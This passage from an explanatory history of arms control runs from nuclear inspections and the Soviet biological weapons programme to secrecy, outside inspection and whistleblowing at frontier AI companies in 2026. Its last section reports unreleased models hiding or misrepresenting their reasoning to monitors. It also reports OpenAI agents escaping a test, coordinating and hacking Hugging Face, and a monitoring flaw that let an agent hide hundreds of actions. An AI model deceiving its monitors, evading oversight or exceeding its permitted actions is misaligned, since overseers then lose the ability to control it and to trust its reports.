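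Coe and Vaynman give Iraq as an example of that confusion. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, so he had reason to fear the inspectors. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

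Open societies share this worry, though less acutely. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because a minister did not want others to see the "bareness of the cupboard". In 1951, a CIA report on disarmament recommended limits on inspection to protect American secrets, even though it described inspection as the only way to be sure the Soviets were complying.

### The narrower agreements

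The nuclear agreements that succeeded required much less than the 1946 plans, and each avoided at least one of the obstacles that had defeated those plans.

President Eisenhower proposed an international agency for peaceful atomic energy in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It inspects nuclear facilities without requiring governments to hand over their mines and plants to an international owner. Inspecting civilian plants is also less threatening, because they usually contain fewer military secrets. The drawback, which the 1946 consultants had foreseen, is that peaceful work can bring a country closer to a bomb. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan as countries that received peaceful nuclear help under Eisenhower's programme and later built weapons.

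The test ban of 1963 avoided the dispute over inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been trying to ban all tests, but underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three. The three countries settled on banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect with its own instruments from outside the others' territory. Neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors, and both went on testing underground.

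Satellites later made it possible to verify limits on missile numbers. Coe and Vaynman contrast a 1964 American proposal to freeze missile numbers, which failed, with a similar agreement in 1972, which succeeded because the United States and the Soviet Union could by then count each other's silos from space. Satellites could not reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles that the two countries discussed in the 1980s. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty instead gave inspectors continuous access to only one missile factory. The Americans devised a sensor for use there that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

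The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 avoided the question of who would disarm first. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, and promised only in general terms to negotiate giving them up. The other members promised never to acquire any, and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on this because both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and neither had to trust the other with its own security. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to join. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

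## Giving up a weapon while a rival cheats

The nuclear agreements let the United States and the Soviet Union keep most of their nuclear weapons. But on 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, which spread disease or the poisons that living things make. He did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same. Two years later Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their own biological weapons programme, a few months before they signed a treaty banning such weapons.

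### Why Nixon gave them up

*Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity* (Wade, 1994) reports that in the early 1960s the United States was drifting into accepting germ weapons and nerve gas, partly under pressure from the Army Chemical Corps. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, spent the summer of 1963 at the government's arms control agency and visited the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. He later recalled an officer explaining that germ weapons were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson saw this as a reason against them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most of its possible enemies could not, so it had nothing to gain from showing the world that a cheap substitute worked.

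Meselson and other scientists petitioned for a review of the policy. Wade writes that their campaign took off in 1968, when nerve gas escaped from an Army test site in Utah and 6,000 sheep died. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, but officials and the public then treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. Nixon's government ordered a review in May 1969. Meselson knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard, and supplied officials with papers during the review. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists one such paper that circulated privately that September.

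The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the weapons. Time's *Defense* reported that the Pentagon had called them necessary to match what the Soviets could do. But civilian officials in the Defense Department and the President's science advisers doubted they were much use. A disease takes days to work, the wind can carry it the wrong way, and a commander cannot know how many enemy soldiers will fall ill. The United States could also threaten to retaliate with nuclear weapons if another country attacked Americans with disease. Reviewers shared Meselson's worry that an American programme would encourage poorer countries to start their own.

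*National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), Nixon's written order, dropped the term "chemical and biological warfare" and set a separate policy for each. The United States kept its chemical weapons for retaliation but limited its biological work to research on defence. The order left unclear what to do about toxins, the poisons that organisms make, and Nixon gave those up too in February 1970. By the end of 1972 the Army had destroyed its biological and toxin stocks, with American and foreign reporters watching.

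Wade gives Nixon and Meselson more credit than anyone else for this outcome, but notes that both superpowers held back mainly out of national interest. Meselson had an easier case to make than Bohr or Franck, who had asked the government to give up an advantage, because he could argue that this weapon was hardly an advantage. He also had better access to the people deciding.

### A treaty without inspectors

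Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes how the Soviet government first opposed the idea, then changed its position in 1971 and worked out the final text with the Americans. The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspections.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. They may keep dangerous organisms for protective or peaceful purposes, in types and quantities those purposes justify, so whether a laboratory breaks the treaty depends partly on its owners' intent. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet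 Union had a veto.

American officials doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. The United States had already given up the weapons, so it lost very little by signing. But the treaty left its members with no agreed way to investigate suspected violations.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since about 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was faltering, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also far behind, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories replaced genetics in schools and laboratories until 1964.

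Zilinskas mostly credits two people with reviving the Soviet biological weapons program. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist in his thirties who became one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He knew from Western colleagues that biologists were learning to alter genes, and he feared that Soviet science would never catch up. The quickest way to get money was to present the new biology as a weapon. "Offer one weapon and you'll get full support," he supposedly said, after complaining that nobody would pay for ten new drugs.

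In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum on using the new techniques for weapons. The account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, who later defected from the programme. He never read the memorandum, but friends told him about it and said Ovchinnikov had modelled it on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for an atomic bomb. Zilinskas dates that appeal to 1938, which is almost certainly too early, since the evidence for fission emerged only that December. Flerov's letter of 1942 would fit better.

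The other was General Yefim Smirnov, a doctor who had run the military programme since the 1950s and had to defend it against colleagues who wanted to close it. Nixon's decision may have helped those colleagues, since the Americans had dropped the weapon partly because it was useless. Smirnov could answer that the Americans were lying and that Ovchinnikov's new biology would make the weapons far better.

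Much of this is inference, because Russia still keeps the papers about the decision secret. But nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed for their 2012 history named Ovchinnikov as the most influential person behind the expansion. Several thought he had little interest in weapons and wanted power and research money. He seems to have proposed weapons because his field needed funds, unlike the scientists in the American bomb project, who had mostly proposed one because they feared an enemy.

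The Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and under a new organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight were plants meant to start production if a major war seemed near. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives a slightly higher total of nearly 50 sites under civilian cover and five military ones.

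Biopreparat was nominally a civilian drug company, and its real civilian work was the first of several layers of secrecy. In 1974 the government issued a decree promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave outsiders a good reason for the new institutes. Scientists who knew that some of the work was secret could be told it was for defence against germ weapons. Those who knew more had to attend briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the Soviet Union had to develop such weapons because the Americans were still doing so.

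Soviet officials guarded the biological weapons programme even more closely than nuclear weapons, because it was about to become illegal. Few people on the General Staff, which planned the country's forces, knew about it. In the early 1990s researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners for a two-volume study of Cold War strategy, and Zilinskas found that the word "biological" never appears in it.

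According to Leitenberg, the expanded programme never had a weapon that could reach the continental United States, so its likely targets were Europe and China. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff may have had China in mind from the start. Soviet and Chinese troops fought along their border in 1969, and using nuclear weapons against large numbers of infantry there would have been politically risky.

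### Did Soviet leaders think the Americans were cheating?

If Soviet leaders suspected that the United States was continuing its offensive programme, the Soviet expansion was another perceived race, like the missile gap. They had some reason for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they also sent messages through a double agent, claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Neither the White House nor the CIA knew about these messages until early 1971, and the government stopped them by the middle of that year.

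In their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called this "a horrendous mistake" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*). They thought it might have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. They also suggested that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax (quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). Two years later Leitenberg was more definite that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty, based on interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and managers of the programme.

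These views are compatible, since a false report could have enlarged one part of the programme without being the reason for the whole programme. Leitenberg also points out that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception. This omission is weak evidence, because the papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the 1971 decision.

Soviet intelligence never located an American weapons site. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the Soviet intelligence services must have known that the United States had given up its programme, but may not have passed this on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help the armed forces get money. Few people had the information to contradict it, and Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, took little interest in military details. Some generals may therefore have sincerely believed that the American programme still existed.

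Openness did not help much either. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited the former American weapons laboratories while the government was converting them for cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. By then the Soviet expansion was already under way. A visitor who saw an empty building also could not be sure that the work had stopped, and some Soviet officials claimed it had moved to a university or a company.

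### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax, a disease that usually affects livestock. A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident that October. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

American analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted messages from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and a visit by the defence minister (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). In early 1980 most American agencies concluded that the Soviets very probably still had an active weapons programme there. The State Department thought the accident had involved weapons stocks, but saw too little evidence that the site was still making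 them (Office of the Historian, *Intelligence Assessment*).

The CIA asked Meselson to look at the evidence. He was sceptical, because most of the reports were second-hand and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk that spring had noticed nothing unusual. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Soviet allies in South-East Asia of attacking people with a poison called yellow rain. Meselson helped to show that the samples were bee droppings, which gave outsiders another reason to doubt the agencies. When Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, Meselson called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, and he told the Senate much the same in 1989.

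Meselson also kept asking to visit the city, but got permission only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the visiting scientists reconstructed the outbreak in 1992 and 1993 without the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. They used a list of 68 dead people whose families were due compensation, gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for the victims, and local pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with the families and friends of 43 of the dead, and with survivors or their relatives, to find out where each person had been before falling ill.

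The researchers identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, and knew the home and workplace of 66 of the 77. They mapped where each of those with known addresses had probably been during the day in the first week of April, and found that 60 had worked or lived in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

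Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip helped the researchers date the exposure. They had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, beginning on Monday 2 April, and gone home each evening. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but in fewer than 2 per cent of the reports for the rest of April. The first people fell ill on 4 April. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from Compound 19 on 2 April, and that Meselson's earlier view had been wrong.

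Secrecy probably led to more deaths. The Soviet military did not tell local health authorities what they were dealing with, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Laboratory tests identified anthrax on 11 April, and the dates in the 1994 study show that at least 21 people had died by the end of that day.

Outside detection of the Sverdlovsk outbreak had mixed success. American intelligence was right that the outbreak came from a military site, 14 years before scientists proved it, but some of its evidence was wrong. The CIA found it suspicious that the army had dealt with the outbreak almost alone, but Meselson and colleagues found that soldiers took little part in the medical response. Early press reports of about a thousand deaths were also far too high. Soviet doctors gave a nearly correct figure of 64 in 1988, along with a false cause. Satellites could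 show that something had gone wrong near a military site, but proof required graves, autopsy notes and conversations with families.

The 1994 study still could not show what the laboratory had been doing. Meselson and colleagues estimated that very little anthrax had escaped, perhaps little enough to have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed. Veterans of the American programme thought the release must have been far larger. Wade asked why the Soviet government would have lied for so long about legal research. People who had worked in the Soviet programme later settled the matter when they said the site was a weapons plant where maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

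### Defectors, denials and failed inspections

Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in late October 1989 and gave Western governments their first inside account of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Kremlin papers described in Hoffman (2010), *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show that in January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry proposed telling the West that it was investigating Sverdlovsk and offering to exchange some information. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the government had said before. The foreign ministry backed down within a day, and two party officials complained that the deputy minister responsible had no right to mention the subject.

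On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Leitenberg dates the protest to March, but Hoffman found a Soviet official's notes of it. The next day, 15 May, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was then negotiating large cuts in other weapons, got a misleading account of the programme from his officials. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal while denying it to Western leaders. Hoffman says only that Gorbachev's role before 15 May is unclear. In August the Soviet foreign minister told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious.

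Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992 and revealed much more. Some of his claims call for caution. He described long-range missiles armed with germ weapons, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviets never completed such a weapon.

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President George Bush that the American accusations were true. That May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted the military's responsibility. When an interviewer asked why he had kept quiet, he answered that nobody had asked him. By his account, the authorities had promised to scrap the Sverdlovsk plant after the accident but moved the work elsewhere.

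Yeltsin banned the programme by decree in April 1992 but, according to Leitenberg, left the same military officials in their posts. In September, after further defections, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to let foreign experts into its military laboratories. The three countries exchanged visits to civilian sites, including Western drug plants, but Russia never opened the military laboratories, and the talks ended in 1996. Western aid worked better than inspection rights, because the American and European programmes that paid to convert Biopreparat's institutes to civilian work gained access to them.

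Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty about how much of it Russia dismantled. Since 2021, the US State Department has said it believes Russia has an offensive programme.

### Was the renunciation a mistake?

Nixon's decision to end the American programme was not necessarily naive, even though the Soviet Union was violating the treaty from the time it came into force in 1975. There is little reason to think that keeping the programme would have made the United States safer. The Soviet programme had existed for about 40 years before 1969, and for most of that time the Americans had one too, so their weapons had not deterred it. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American work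 before 1969, and that the Soviets apparently copied American designs from carelessly published reports. More American research would probably have given Soviet scientists more to copy, and it would have made Smirnov's false argument true.

The United States could also risk restraint because it still had nuclear weapons and defensive research to rely on. York's case for delaying the hydrogen bomb used similar reasoning. A government cannot easily retaliate for an epidemic with nuclear weapons if it does not know who started it, but keeping germ weapons would not have solved that problem.

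The harder criticism is that the treaty had no inspections, so Western governments could suspect a violation for ten years and do little about it. Better inspections might have helped, but the Soviet government would probably have refused them in 1972, as it had refused nuclear inspections. In that case, the choice was between a weak treaty and none. Even the weak treaty meant that Soviet leaders had to hide the programme, and Pasechnik's evidence mattered largely because it showed that they were violating the treaty.

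Wade is only half right to credit Nixon with averting an arms race in genetically engineered weapons, because the Soviet Union raced anyway. The American decision did not persuade Soviet leaders to follow. It is also weak evidence on whether a country could safely give up a weapon it really needed.

### Asilomar

While Biopreparat was being built in secret, Western biologists were openly debating the same techniques. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with journalists present. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions where the possible danger was greater, and to postpone the riskiest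 experiments. The following year the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued rules based on their advice for the scientists it funded.

Szilard had tried to limit what researchers published. The biologists instead published their worries and limited what people did in the laboratory. Their openness let critics challenge the proposed precautions, and the eventual rules were enforceable because the research depended on public money.

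The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda because they had enough trouble agreeing about accidents and the treaty banning the weapons was about to come into force. Several Soviet biologists attended the meeting. Nothing agreed there applied to Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons programme, because it did not publish its experiments or need American grants.

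## Secrecy, warnings and dissent at AI companies

Frontier AI developers in 2026 are far more open than Biopreparat was, but more secretive than the biologists at Asilomar. They sell their products to the public and publish long reports on the dangers, but they withhold their strongest models and most of what they know about training them.

### What the companies keep secret

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Mills's sources, more than two dozen in all, said that many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. Some models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.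 Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

AI companies sometimes disclose models they have not released. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report describing one it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Outsiders therefore knew roughly how useful the model was but could not try it.

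The companies impose this secrecy themselves, through employment contracts, trade secret law and limits on who can use which computers. They want to protect their commercial lead and stop thieves from taking a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. No American law makes AI research secret from its creation, as the Restricted Data rule does for nuclear weapons research. A researcher can leave one company for its main rival, as nobody at Los Alamos could, and can usually describe the dangers in general terms without risking prison.

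Once a company releases a model, thousands of outsiders can look for its faults, but if the company uses it only for its own research, they depend on what the company tells them. When Anthropic held back a model in the spring of 2026 because of its hacking ability, Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* suggested that companies might soon routinely hold back their best models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

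### What outsiders may inspect

Most outside inspection is voluntary. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It studied the risk that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, would escape control inside the companies that made them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot.

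That July, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had managed to communicate, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the terms of the investigation unusually openly. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and excluded its own investigation, its planned repairs and earlier incidents in training. It shared more than a thousand full transcripts, but it could remove any non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR kept the right to say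 whether the cuts mattered, and said they did not.

METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. But an investigator who needs an invitation has more reason to be tactful than a government inspector with a legal right of entry.

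A second exercise at OpenAI gave outsiders deeper access but let them tell the public less. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied them on site and that their OpenAI laptops never left the building. The researchers found several flaws, including a way for an agent to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. This time the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

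According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should also be able to run every model involved in an incident, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. After Amodei called in September for independent evaluators inside AI companies, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the companies have done good things but have not delivered the "employee-like access" Anthropic promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

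Governments test some models too, also by agreement, and one such test is a good argument for giving outsiders access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how an American government centre found two security flaws in one of the company's agents. OpenAI's defences made the flaws look harmless at first, but the government team combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time.

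### The warnings of 2026

Several researchers left AI companies or made their fears public early in the year. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter saying that "the world is in peril", PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*.

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People could sign it without agreeing that anyone should slow down yet. The Army had stopped Szilard's petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, but Anthropic endorsed this statement. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's head of safety (Mowshowitz,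 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It was therefore more an appeal to the government than dissent within the companies.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September was closer to dissent. Coxon wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon also called on other staff to rethink their work (*Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

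Coxon spent three years in total at OpenAI and Anthropic, though some headlines attributed all three to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) says he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still owned OpenAI equity. Sceptics often dismiss talk of extinction as marketing. That charge is hard to sustain against Coxon because he gave up the Anthropic shares, but his doing so is not evidence that he is right.

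Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He feared it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners", and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. He was arguing about where the race was heading, not exposing misconduct. In Hirschman's terms, he used exit and voice together, which Rotblat had not been free to do.

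Colleagues soon backed him up. In remarks quoted by the science magazine Nautilus, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, put the chance of everyone dying as a result of superintelligence at about 50 per cent, mostly because of what people do in the next few years to a decade. Another researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

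These percentages are personal judgements. Neither Hubinger nor Irving derived a figure from a calculation that someone else could check, whereas the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had an equation they could debate. Two well-informed people can evidently reach very different figures. Still, the numbers show that the worry is common among people with first-hand knowledge of the technology, including some whose employers would profit from playing it down.

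Hubinger's and Irving's statements count as early warnings because they described the danger publicly while governments and companies could still change course. They also reached politicians much faster than Franck's report reached Stimson. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon within a day and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But when an interviewer asked Kelly Loeffler, a member of President Donald Trump's administration, whether it shared the fear of extinction, she said "we are in a race with China". She added that the government wanted to manage AI responsibly, and that American companies led because they were doing so.

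The employees who spoke to Mills in November did so anonymously. They described internal debates and the general results of tests, and the published account contains nothing that would help a rival build a model. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety. Two dozen sources are too few to show how common that view is in companies with thousands of employees, and readers cannot judge how much each source had seen. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, said that Americans deserved "to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The employees would have to give their names to testify, so the protection they have matters.

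### From exit agreements to whistleblower laws

Two years earlier, speaking out could have had much worse consequences for employees. In March 2024, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* described a report for the State Department whose interviewees included worried staff at several AI companies. Many of these staff thought they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public.

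In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or disclosing that the agreements existed. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, and the company said it would not enforce the terms.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they worried about were legal. They asked companies to drop agreements that bar criticism, to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with their boards and with regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after those channels had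 failed.

Since then, OpenAI's former staff have become freer to criticise it. In 2026, Coxon attacked the company by name while still owning equity in it. The law has also changed, though it gives the most protection to people who report to officials.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
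| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Conduct they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A supervisor or a public body, usually after trying to tell the employer |
| Illinois's general whistleblower law | Employees | Conduct they believe in good faith is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A supervisor or a government agency, or in a court or legislative hearing |
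| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and failures to deal with serious dangers | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or managers |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Its special protection does not cover an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety, although California's general law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking. The provisions in the table offer little to Coxon or to Mills's sources, because none was written for people who post on X or talk to journalists.

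SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from using models internally. Companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish, and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials can learn things that the public cannot.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The first violation can cost up to $1 million. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to pass a law requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

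In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have introduced the FRONTIER Act. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes it as essentially a federal version of the California and New York laws, including reports on internal use. He generally supports such rules but doubts that they will do much to constrain a company that treats them as paperwork. He complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its real policy.

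### Anthropic's case for building more slowly

The leaders of these companies justify continuing their work with reasons that the physicists of 1940 would have recognised. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. He hoped that Anthropic could get companies to compete on safety, but AI had begun to advance so quickly that he now wanted to slow the pace.

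His next essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came out on 30 November with proposals for legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists them:

- risk assessments before a company trains a powerful model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with power to block a dangerous model
- outside evaluators working inside the companies
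- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to build its successor
- limits on training or using models whose abilities have outrun their safeguards

Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. It had moved more than 100 employees from that research to alignment and safety.

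Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He did not want authoritarian states to develop the technology first, and he believed that AI could be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks the company would notice in time.

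Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay had happened, since the company alone had seen the original date and would decide when the safety work was finished. The same objection applies to the 14-day wait, because Anthropic draws the line between safety research and research that makes models more capable.

The blogger did find one reason to believe in the delay. Anthropic had already mentioned it in October in the documents for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Groves had no such disclosure requirement when he ran the Manhattan Project. Securities law gives outsiders a little evidence that they would not have about a military programme, although it was not designed to control dangerous technology.

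### The government's part

The US government has not taken over frontier AI development, but some of its advisers have suggested something close to it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a report whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. The commission wanted Congress to give AI companies long-term contracts and funding because it feared China would get there first, but its report offered little evidence that China was running a comparable programme.

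A year later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, though the two projects are quite different in substance. The Energy Department is to pool its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to train AI for research, with help from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The government announced the project publicly, and its stated aims are faster scientific discovery, national security and cheaper energy.

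The sharpest conflict between a company and the state was over military use of Claude, Anthropic's model, which the Defense Department was already using on classified networks. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI could turn scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it had no plans for illegal surveillance, and that decisions about military operations belonged to the government, not to a contractor.

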